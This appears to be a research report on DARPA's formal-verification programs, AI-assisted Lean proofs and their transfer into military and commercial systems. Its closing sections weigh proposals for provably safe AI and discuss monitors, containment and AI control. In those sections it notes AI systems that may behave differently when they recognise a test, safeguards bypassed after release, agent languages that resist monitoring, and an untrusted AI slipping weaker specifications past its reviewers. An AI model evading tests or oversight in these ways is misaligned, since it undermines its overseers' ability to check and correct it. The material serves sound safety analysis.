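  Nat.pos_of_ne_zero (by rintro rfl; simp at h)

theorem le_multiple (d k : ℕ) (h : 0 < k) : d ≤ d * k :=
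  Nat.le_mul_of_pos_right d h

theorem divisor_le (d n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (hd : d ∣ n) : d ≤ n := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := hd
  exact le_multiple d k (factor_pos d k hn)
```

The part of each theorem before `:=` is the statement, with the numbers and assumptions in parentheses and the conclusion after the last colon. The rest is the proof. In the main theorem, the `obtain` line gets a *k* from the assumption that *d* divides *n* and replaces *n* with *dk*. The last line applies the first lemma and then the second. Lean checks that each step supplies exactly what the next one needs. Without the assumption `hn`, the first lemma has no input and the proof fails.

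Now suppose the author had written "*n* = *dk* for *k* a natural number", as mathematicians often do, and an AI took this to mean every *k* instead of some *k*. It could then translate the original theorem, the false one, as follows:

```lean
theorem divisor_le_wrong (d n : ℕ) (h : ∀ k, n = d * k) : d ≤ n := by
  have h1 := h 1
  omega
```

Lean correctly accepts this. Setting *k* to 1 gives *n* = *d*, so *d* ≤ *n*. But setting *k* to 0 gives *n* = 0, so the theorem applies only when both numbers are zero. The author would have a correct proof of a nearly empty statement but mistake it for confirmation of a false theorem. The mistake here takes a moment to spot, but a research paper may rest on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can cause the same problem.

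Lea uses three labels for theorems. "Formalized" means that Lean accepts the file with no gaps in the proof. "Verified" means that a second tool has also replayed the proof, compared the statements and looked for unapproved axioms. Neither label shows that the formal statement means what was intended, so the third label, "audited", can only be set by a person. It disappears if anything the theorem depends on changes.

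### Teams, kickoff and first results

The *expMath* kickoff almost certainly took place in March 2026, although a version of DARPA's program page dates it to March 2025. The earlier date can't be right, because DARPA issued the solicitation on April 30, 2025, and accepted proposals until July 15. An amended copy of the solicitation gives March 3 as the posting date, but bidders at the April 23 information day were still waiting for the document. The kickoff talks also addressed the program's performers, and there were none until spring 2026.

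DARPA chose 13 university-based teams that month, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). The contract record, HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), lists 43 bids and an award to UCLA of up to $5,046,736, running from March 18, 2026, to March 18, 2029. Wei Wang leads the UCLA team, which includes the Fields medalist Terence Tao and plans to work with Lean and Isabelle.

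The University of Maryland and MIT have $2.6 million for a project that records how experts reason, including their failed attempts, and turns the record into training material (University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*). Published papers leave out nearly all of this reasoning, so the data could be valuable. NYU is building a translator between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians write in. A team from UC Irvine and USC is studying how AI tools affect mathematical discovery. If the other awards are similar in size, the whole program costs between $35 million and $65 million.

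DARPA does not seem to have published any evaluation results, although the first round was due around September 2026. The most detailed result so far is the NYU team's own test of Lea, on a known formula about partitions. A partition of *n* is a way to write *n* as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring the order. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Draw a partition as rows of dots, longest first, and its Durfee square is the largest square of dots that fits in the top left corner. For 2+2 the square has side 2, and for the other four it has side 1. Sorting all partitions by the side *s* of this square gives

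Σ *p*(*n*)*X*ⁿ = Σ *X*^(*s*²) / [(1 − *X*)(1 − *X*²)⋯(1 − *X*ˢ)]²,

where *p*(*n*) is the number of partitions of *n*, and the sums run over all *n* and *s* from 0 upward. For *n* = 4, the term with *s* = 1 contributes 4 and the term with *s* = 2 contributes 1, which makes 5.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had no definition of a Durfee square. A mathematician outlined the proof in a few chat messages, and Lea, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced a complete Lean proof. It used 24.7 million tokens and delegated work to sub-agents 38 times. Most of the mathematician's 28 messages confirmed choices Lea had proposed. The one serious correction came near the end, when Lea proposed a valid theorem that wasn't the formula the mathematician had asked for. An automatic run might well have proved that theorem and stopped. The mathematician already knew the argument, so this tested Lea's ability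 to translate a proof into Lean, not to discover one.

Eduardo Teixeira, who co-leads the NYU project, has also used AI in research papers with expMath support. Lea checked several proofs for *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026). For *Sharp discretization of Lₚ norms* (2026), Teixeira and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial GPT-6.2 Astra to explore approaches and help with a counting argument.

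In April 2026, DARPA's Defense Sciences Office announced a separate program on mathematics for AI agents, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026). DARPA complains that developers use trial and error to decide which agents in a team talk to each other and what they exchange. In the 16-month first phase, with awards capped at $2 million each, some research teams will model each agent as a mathematical operator that turns inputs into outputs, and use the models to design faster and more reliable teams of agents. Other research teams will look for general laws in scientific data. Their agents must rediscover a known law using only literature from before its discovery, and then find a new one. In the 18-month second phase, agents may rewrite their own code and perhaps develop their own language, which DARPA compares to the "Neuralese" of the forecast *AI 2027*. DARPA presents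 such a language as an advance, but in the forecast it made AI systems harder for people to monitor. Work was due to start in September 2026, and DARPA does not seem to have announced any awards.

### How 2026 changed the problem

Slashdot reported that DARPA's program manager, Patrick Shafto, showed a slide at the April 2025 information day stating that OpenAI's o1 model "continues to abjectly fail at basic math". DARPA's program page still describes a "wide gap" between AI and research in pure mathematics, although most of that gap closed within eight months of the program's kickoff.

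In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). In August, OpenAI solved ten more open problems, each with a Lean certificate, for about $2,000 of computing in total (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). A model that OpenAI began training on August 28 had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 others by September 21 (OpenAI, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). In October the company released 722 AI-written manuscripts, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Of the three famous problems DARPA used to mark out its test fields, only P versus NP appears to remain open.

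These results overcame DARPA's second bottleneck, proving lemmas, and much of the labor of formalization. Axiom, one of five companies that presented at the kickoff, already had a system that translates a plain-language problem into Lean and proves it. The system had solved some open problems in about 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify a paper in Lean. Nobody has published a score on DARPA's missing-lemma test, so its 90% target may still be unmet, but a model that settles decades-old conjectures would probably do well at restoring lemmas to a textbook.

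DARPA's requirement of formal proof has held up better than its forecast. In First Proof, a test that leading mathematicians run independently of the AI companies, AI models attempted ten research questions in 2026, before the summer's advances, and the best model got six or seven basically right (Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who conceived the test, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". If a proof is written in Lean, software checks it and the referee doesn't have to, provided that the formal statement is right.

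When a proof is checked in Lean, the problem is often that the formal statement doesn't match the paper's theorem. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, and the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error were not among them, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. But theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the post reporting that, for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did. Xena recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code and notes that nobody has yet applied them systematically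 to these papers. Lean itself also had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false statement through. Faithful translation is therefore still an open goal for expMath, and it is more urgent than in 2025 because there is much more to check.

Useful abstractions are harder to judge. A proof can settle a famous question without giving anyone a lemma to use elsewhere, and DARPA wrote in 2025 that understanding, more than technical correctness, drives mathematics forward. The Durfee proof needed cleaning up before it could join Mathlib, even though a mathematician had guided it throughout. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI but warns that a rush to formalize everything will do "lasting damage". The damage would most likely be to definitions. If AI systems formalize one concept in five incompatible ways, later proofs can't easily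 build on one another, and a poor definition becomes very hard to change once thousands of proofs depend on it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries. DARPA could support this by changing its test to count how often later proofs in a library use a given lemma, which a computer can do. That would measure usefulness better than checking whether an AI guessed what an author had already written.

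Openness is another remaining reason to fund university teams. OpenAI's strongest results came from a model that outsiders could not use, and the company chose which results to publish. Thirteen university teams with a few million dollars each are unlikely to build a better prover, but they can build translators, libraries and tests that anyone can inspect.

The 2025 design neglected human understanding more than any other goal. Patel and colleagues cite a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers wanted full or partial human control over formalization, and two-thirds wanted to keep control of the strategy while handing over the mechanical work. In October 2026, expMath was among the supporters of the Caltech Mathathon, a contest at the California Institute of Technology. The organizers planned to give a hundred teams 40 hours to solve open problems with leading AI models. Each team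 would then defend its results before mathematicians, who would assess how well the team understood the work (Caltech (2026)).

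## What reached fielded military and commercial systems

Shull, who directs the Pentagon's work on advanced computing and software, reported in *Provable Security* (2026) that the department counts more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods tools into military acquisition programs. The number is hard to interpret because Shull did not name the programs and DARPA uses "transition" for a handover for further development as well as for operational use. The known cases are easier to judge with three grades. A result is *demonstrated* if it has worked in a test, *integrated* if someone has built it into a product, and in *routine service* if people rely on it in ordinary operations.

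### seL4 and the HACMS tools

In April 2017, as HACMS was ending, Rockwell Collins announced a DARPA contract to use the program's methods in support of Navy programs. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports that the company had already demonstrated the methods on drones and on a helmet that improves a soldier's vision. Neither the company nor the Navy seems to have said which systems the work covered or whether any of them entered service. DARPA reports later successes on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but gives no details. The trucks may not be a new application, because the HACMS ground team had already worked on one. Based on the public evidence, all of these uses count as demonstrated rather than fielded.

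The best-documented attempt since then involves RapidEdge, the Collins mission computer for small drones. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reported that RapidEdge's software ran unmodified on seL4. The team ran the software in a Linux virtual machine on a development board connected to a simulator of the aircraft and its payload. The system completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

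RapidEdge needs several processor cores to run fast enough, but seL4's multicore support was still in development, so two of RapidEdge's applications ran in the simulator instead of on seL4. The rest shared a single virtual machine, so an intruder who got into it could reach everything there, as in the first step of the Little Bird's conversion. Collins planned to add a firewall, a network guard and a monitor for unusual behavior, and then to move to newer flight hardware. RapidEdge is a product, but its combination with seL4 has only been demonstrated.

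ARSENAL, a similar Army project for uncrewed ground vehicles, combines seL4 with ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. Lide (2026) presented it at a conference of seL4 users in September 2026 and mostly described what it will do once the Army adopts it.

seL4 has gone further in commercial products. The Chinese electric-car maker NIO, for instance, has built part of its SkyOS vehicle software on the kernel. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* also mentions aerospace, infrastructure, defense and secure communications, and adds that many products can't be made public. Military use may therefore be wider than it looks. On the other hand, a product that contains seL4 doesn't necessarily use a configuration that the proofs cover.

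### Cryptol and SAW at Amazon

The clearest example of routine use is at Amazon, whose cloud business checks cryptographic code with two tools from Galois. Cryptol, which Galois developed for the NSA around 2000, is a language for specifying a cryptographic algorithm in a form close to the mathematics of its published standard. The Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), which the NSA also supported, checks whether a program computes the same function as a Cryptol specification.

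For example, one step of the SHA-256 algorithm combines three 32-bit words, *x*, *y* and *z*. The standard defines the result, bit by bit, as

(*x* AND *y*) XOR (NOT *x* AND *z*).

Programmers often write *z* XOR (*x* AND (*y* XOR *z*)) instead, which takes three operations rather than four. SAW runs the code on symbols in place of numbers to get a formula for the output. It then uses a solver to search for an input on which this formula and the specification give different outputs, which avoids the 2⁹⁶ runs needed to test every input. No such input exists here, because both formulas give the corresponding bit of *y* where a bit of *x* is 1, and that of *z* where it is 0.

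By 2018, engineers from Galois and Amazon had made this check part of the development of s2n, Amazon's library for encrypting connections. Whenever a programmer proposes a change, a server derives the formula again from the new code and compares it with the same specification. If the programmer has only reorganized a function, the comparison usually still succeeds without anyone editing a proof. This helps explain why Amazon needed a proof engineer for only three of the 956 changes that DARPA cites. However, SAW generally has to follow each loop to its end, so a proof often covers only inputs of particular lengths. It also covers only the functions for which someone has written a specification.

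DARPA treats Amazon as its main evidence that the Defense Department could do the same. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, DARPA deputy director Rob McHenry said that Amazon had taken "early technology coming out of the HACMS program", tested it and then scaled it up. This may be true of some tools, but it gives HACMS too much credit for Cryptol, which is about ten years older and got its defense funding from the NSA.

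Amazon also has a stronger incentive to verify its software than a defense contractor does, because it writes, updates and runs s2n itself and benefits directly when a proof prevents a failure. In defense, a contractor usually writes the software, and a military service bears most of the consequences if it fails. *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (Fisher, 2025) reports that verified code at Amazon often ran faster than the code it replaced, and that managers were easier to persuade to pay for speed than for security.

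### The Assured Autonomy tools after the program

The tools from Assured Autonomy have mostly remained research software, and none seems to have entered a fielded vehicle. NNV and Marabou have both had major new versions, and Berkeley's Scenic language is now part of ScenicProver, which combines simulation with proof. The 2021 Cessna flights are still the most realistic public test of the program's runtime assurance.

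DARPA has also stopped including Assured Autonomy in the work it promotes to the services. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), by an Army adviser to DARPA's director and two colleagues at the agency, lists DARPA work that the Army could use. It omits Assured Autonomy but names five programs with tools for securing systems, all for ordinary software, and four newer programs that the Army could help steer, including ANSR and PROVERS.

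### Autonomy without proof

Self-flying aircraft have attracted military customers sooner than the methods for verifying them have. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, an experimental jet based on the F-16, in close-range mock combat against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 from the operational fleet for the first time under VENOM, a DARPA and Air Force program that turns standard fighters into AI test aircraft. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software.

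DARPA's helicopter program, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), funded manufacturer Sikorsky's MATRIX autonomy software. The Army received an experimental H-60Mx Black Hawk with MATRIX in March 2026, according to Scientific Frontline's *DARPA-developed autonomous helicopter technology transitions to U.S. Army* (2026).

| Aircraft | Status | Assurance described in public |
|---|---|---|
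| X-62A | Experimental jet | Safety pilots aboard; automatic limits that return control to them |
| VENOM F-16 | Test aircraft converted from standard jets | Test pilot with a switch to take control; unchanged core software; ground tests and simulation since 2024; airworthiness flights before the AI flights |
| H-60Mx with MATRIX | Army "flying laboratory" | Tests from basic maneuvers to whole missions, including simulated failures |

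The X-62A's automatic limits are a form of runtime assurance, with a test pilot as the backup controller. Pilots are good backups because they can recognize dangers that nobody specified. But this method can't be used on an aircraft with nobody aboard. When a Black Hawk with MATRIX flew empty in 2022, its safety depended on the software, earlier testing and whatever precautions the crew on the ground had taken.

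No public account of these flights appears to credit a formal proof or one of DARPA's verification programs. Proof would have been difficult at the pace of the X-62A tests. DARPA said the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, more than ten times the amount of code in seL4.

Security also seems to have been a separate matter. In July 2024, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth flew in the autonomous ALIAS helicopter. Mills and colleagues recount that she then walked over to the Army's own autonomous test helicopter, and that her first question was how to protect such systems from hackers. DARPA's director answered by describing HACMS, which had ended seven years earlier.

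All three are still test aircraft, so their autonomy has not reached routine service either, but the services have begun to buy autonomy for use. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that accompany piloted fighters, and six other companies are competing to supply the autonomy software, as Novelly (2026) reports in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. Proof is harder to sell because it mostly prevents failures that might never have happened, whereas autonomy lets a service do something new.

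### The 2025 campaign

DARPA spent much of 2025 trying to create that demand. In February it demonstrated its tools at its headquarters and urged the department's managers to use them. Albon (2025) reports in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that some of the tools had reached official acquisition programs, but adoption was limited. Fisher, who by then directed the responsible office, blamed "learned helplessness". Officials had come to accept software flaws as unavoidable and paid billions of dollars to fix them after attacks. In June, more than 300 people from government, industry and universities attended a colloquium, described by Daigle (2025) in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*.

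The main part of the campaign is the Resilient Software Systems Capstone program. DARPA and the services jointly fund projects of about 24 months on real military platforms, and measure how much the tools improve security and how much money, time and expertise they require. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) names the first platform, General Atomics' MQ-9 Reaper drone. The Air Force chose it partly because the technical and cultural barriers were lower than elsewhere. That was a reasonable first choice, but good results on the Reaper won't show that the tools suit a more difficult platform.

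Oren Edwards, the Air Force engineer in charge of the project, said the tools would analyze past versions of the Reaper's software, from the user interface to the flight control commands, to show that they find flaws better than conventional testing does. This is narrower than the overhaul of the Reaper's code that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, and it wouldn't put verified software on a Reaper in service. Old versions are useful for the comparison because engineers already know some of the flaws that testing found or missed. For the comparison to be fair, though, the people running the new tools shouldn't know those flaws in advance.

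Fisher expected projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA, which stands in for the Space Force, to start within a month or two of the June announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025). In September the Army was still deciding what to include and was considering a whole acquisition line instead of one vehicle. Shull's May 2026 briefing described the capstones as under way and dated them 2025 to 2028. None seems to have published results by early December 2026. If the MQ-9 project keeps to its original schedule, it will end around mid-2027.

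DARPA also set up a smaller accelerator that gives seed money to toolmakers working with defense contractors. Each project lasts 18 months and includes red-team assessments before and after the tools are applied, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. Comparing the two assessments should give better evidence than a demonstration alone, if DARPA publishes the failures as well as the successes.

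### Why transfer is slow

One obstacle is that a DARPA program's funding ends before anyone else has budgeted for the result. ALIAS had a receiving office, the Army's project manager for utility helicopters. The program moved to Army aviation in December 2024, but the helicopter did not arrive until March 2026. The HACMS tools had no comparable customer, and DARPA itself awarded the 2017 contract for Navy work. Joint funding of the capstones is meant to give each service a stake before DARPA's funding ends. Fisher's transition plan also called for "sustainment models", ways to keep paying for the tools afterward.

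A service is more likely to pay if it expects to save money. McHenry argues that slightly more investment at the start will "practically eliminate" debugging. The department's acquisition office assessed one product in 2025 and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but Shull's briefing doesn't identify the product or give any figures. seL4 cost an estimated two to three times as much as ordinary software, which suggests that the extra initial investment can be more than slight, at least for a full proof of correctness.

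Collins illustrates the shortage of trained people. Collins and its predecessor, Rockwell Collins, supplied the AAMP7, led the HACMS air team and built tools for CASE, and Collins now leads a PROVERS team. Cofer worked on HACMS, CASE and PROVERS. The best-documented defense work therefore still depends heavily on one company's specialists. In July 2026, Cofer said that large technology companies were using formal methods at scale but that barriers remained in defense and aerospace, according to CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026).

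PROVERS tries to reduce the need for specialists, and Collins is building PROVERS tools into the automatic checks that its programmers already run. DARPA's *Request for Information* also describes a draft guide meant to help bidders without expertise plan how to use formal methods. A guide can help a company decide what to buy or whom to hire, but the company still needs an engineer who can tell whether a specification is right.

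Few contractors will hire such people unless a contract pays for them, and the lack of such contracts is partly why the Orange Book failed. Shull still lists as a barrier the lack of guidance that recognizes and rewards formal methods. In its report on the 2026 defense authorization bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods work into production. Shull's draft includes "ratcheting levels", a series of deliverables that a contract could require. The table below takes its deliverables from the draft and uses the survey drone to illustrate them.

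| Level | What the contractor delivers | Example for the survey drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the architecture, extracted automatically | A map of every connection between radio, altimeter and control program |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | The exact form of an acceptable height reading or command |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety | No message can overwrite the control program's memory |
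| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties | The height stays at or above 30 meters if gusts stay within the limit |
| 5 | Full specifications of correct behavior, with security proofs against defined threats | The code does what its specification requires, even if an attacker controls the radio |

The levels are practical because a contracting officer can check whether a deliverable exists without understanding the proof, and because a program can start with something inexpensive. But Shull's summary of level 3, "No data corruption, no data leakage", is too strong, because a memory-safe program can still send data to the wrong place or leak it through timing. At level 4, the value of the proof depends on who chooses the properties, and a contractor could choose ones that are easy to prove. In May, DARPA (2026) asked for ideas on graduated levels of assurance, with answers due in June.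 The department does not seem to have made any level a general requirement yet. Technology chiefs at the companies that joined its round tables all said they supported stronger standards, though saying so at a meeting commits them to little.

Approval rules are another obstacle because they are designed for systems that developers finish, test and then mostly leave alone. DARPA says testing a typical upgrade to an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. More than 80 programs now follow a newer acquisition policy that requires working software at least once a year, so a test cycle that long no longer fits. ARCOS tried to speed up collecting evidence, and the capstones are testing whether tools can produce evidence for airworthiness and security approvals during development.

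Collins also plans to run new RapidEdge functions in a separate "sandbox" virtual machine, which seL4 would isolate from the rest of the system, so that officials could approve them quickly. This could greatly reduce retesting, but officials would still have to evaluate any commands that the new functions send to the aircraft. Even the basic certification rules for learned components are unfinished. Cofer is on a committee of the standards body SAE that is developing certification guidance for machine learning aboard aircraft, so some of the experience from Assured Autonomy could inform future rules.

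Old code can be hard to verify even when everyone wants to, in some cases because the source code is gone and the department has only the compiled program. DARPA's Assured Micropatching program developed tools to repair such programs with small, targeted changes and evidence that the rest still works. The Army tried them in 2024 on a Polaris MRZR, the same kind of light vehicle that HRL used in Assured Autonomy. Mills and colleagues report that a red team inside the system could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. But they describe the Army's successes with formal methods over the past decade as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

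Jake Kwon, an Army general quoted in the same article, wants formal methods in the requirements for new weapons because the Army "can ill afford to retrofit" them later. The successor to the MQ-9A Reaper would be a natural place to start. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), the Air Force lost dozens of MQ-9As in the Iran war and now wants large numbers of a cheaper replacement much sooner than it had planned. The capstone's findings may arrive too late to influence that aircraft's requirements, and a hurried program has little time for methods that require more work at the start.

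## Lessons for programs that seek provable AI safety

Few weapons contain verified software yet, but DARPA's work on it has also drawn interest from people who worry about advanced AI. They want mathematical guarantees that a very capable AI system will not do serious harm, and some cite HACMS or seL4 as a precedent. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder modeled on DARPA, has built a program around this idea. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, has been ARIA's chief executive since February 2026.

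### The argument

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. Its 17 authors include Wing, Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. The paper calls for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can check. This is Wing's *E, M ⊨ P*, except that the environment *E* now covers every part of the world that matters to the specification, rather than only the gusts around a drone.

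The case for provable AI safety starts with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on the assumption that a system will behave in use as it did when tested, which may be false for an AI that can recognize a test. A proof that covers every input doesn't need that assumption.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and calls proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and a simple program can check a proof written by a far more intelligent system. People could therefore use an AI's designs without trusting the AI. Under this proposal, if terrorists asked an AGI for a deadly virus, the data center, the DNA synthesizer and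 the delivery drones would not operate without a proof of safety for each.

To get from the defense record to this conclusion, one needs four premises:

- Proofs have stopped capable attackers.
- People can specify the harm they want to prevent.
- AI is making proofs cheap.
- A small verified part can contain a large unverified one.

### Attackers

HACMS supports the claim about attackers for one kind of property, the separation of software components. A red team with the source code and full control of the camera's Linux system could not reach the flight controls. The engineers' own article, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, says the method works for properties that the arrangement of components can enforce. It works less well if a property depends on large trusted components, or if the arrangement changes while the system runs.

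An AI agent that writes programs and starts other agents constantly changes how its software is arranged. Engineers could confine the whole agent to one partition and let it rearrange the software inside. But an agent that sends email and edits code needs many channels out of its partition, whereas the camera needed only a mailbox. Isolation can limit where the agent's messages go but can't determine whether a permitted message is harmful.

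The HACMS attackers were also human. The evidence about AI attackers is thin but encouraging. The Claude agent that attacked a verified compression program in 2026 found two bugs, both outside the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can do what is provably impossible, but a proof applies to a model of the machine. The row-hammer attack worked because real memory didn't match the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem and discuss extending proofs down to the physics of the hardware. DARPA assumed in HACMS that the hardware worked, so those trials don't show whether such proofs would succeed.

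### Specifying harm

The specifications that worked in defense programs were narrow, such as staying within 1.5 meters of a centerline or preventing one program from accessing another's memory. No DARPA program has defined "harm" for a system acting in an open world. The HACMS air team deliberately avoided defining it by treating every authorized command as legitimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Most of the defense work would be at about level 3, handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels are hard. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use a measurable substitute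 for harm, but one that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. An AI told to reduce reported injuries might discourage people from reporting them.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), the best-known critique, argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

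Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

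A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the proposals also include a more modest device, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Checking an order against a list is easy to specify, but a list can't include viruses that nobody has seen, and those are a large part of what people fear from advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

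The same difficulty arises within software. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every other system the program might affect, including undiscovered flaws. Defense programs have mostly proved that software resists attack. The ambitious version of provable AI safety needs proof that a program won't harm anything else, which is far harder.

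Omohundro replied in the same discussion that the aim was to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks, and that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. This goal is more modest than proving that an AGI will do no harm, and the defense record supports it much better.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as flights get longer. If the model of the survey drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong each second, the guarantee is 94% for a one-minute flight but less than 3% for an hour. To guarantee 99% for an hour, ε would have to be about 1 in 360,000.

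They also reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs one that is good enough for a single plan.

Some researchers think the missing step is better definitions. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) hopes to repeat the success of cryptographers, who turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then built mechanisms that provably meet them. Preventing harm is a much broader goal than keeping a message secret, though. RESI also plans to look for impossibility results, which would at least show when a goal needs restating.

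### Cheaper proofs

The prediction about proofs came true. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that verifying seL4 had taken people "gargantuan effort" and that AI would have to do such work quickly and at scale. Omohundro later relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, which was too cautious.

Dickson had already granted that AI would help prove theorems, but argued that modeling and specification are the harder work. Most of that critique still applies if AI makes proofs easier to produce. The AI-written proofs about Signal's encryption library, for instance, are only as good as the specifications and processor descriptions behind them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's program, Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

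AI can also help people check specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the survey drone, "30 meters above the launch point" and "30 meters above the ground below" mean the same thing over a flat field. The search would turn up a flight toward a hillside, and an engineer would see immediately which rule was intended. This works only if someone has thought of both versions. If the AI has to suggest the second one, people are relying on it to notice what they missed.

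Another proposal is to replace the neural network with code that engineers can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. They could do this because addition has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of a pedestrian or of good medical advice.

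### Containment and its price

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks the world model against events and a trusted backup that takes over when the model is wrong. Assured Autonomy provides good evidence that this arrangement can keep a vehicle safe without any proof about its neural network, but the program also showed that it causes false alarms and interrupts missions. A commercial AI that often stopped because of false alarms would lose customers to one without a monitor.

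Finding the backup is harder. An aircraft on a runway can stop, and a power company could return to the conventional controls it used before AI. An AI that designs new drugs has no simple substitute, so its backup is to do nothing, which is safe but gives up the benefit. Containment is therefore most promising where people already have an adequate way to do the job.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect verifying each new system to become much cheaper once there are good specifications and methods to reuse. Experience with seL4 partly supports this. Engineers have reused its proofs for more than 15 years, but they still have to do proof work for each new type of processor.

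### Where the analogy breaks

DARPA's security programs assumed an attacker outside the system. HACMS did let the red team control a component inside the helicopter, which is the closest its trials came to the problem of an untrustworthy AI. But the engineers knew which component was untrusted, and the helicopter could fly without it. With an advanced AI, the component people can't trust also does the valuable work, so shutting it off stops that work.

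The untrusted AI may also help build the safeguards meant to constrain it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reasonably argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct for all cases. Even an AI that can't cheat the checker could still propose a weaker specification, and people might approve it. The program's approach is meant to reduce the need for trustworthy AI, but Ammann lists as an open question how much it still depends on AI agents remaining reliable and aligned.

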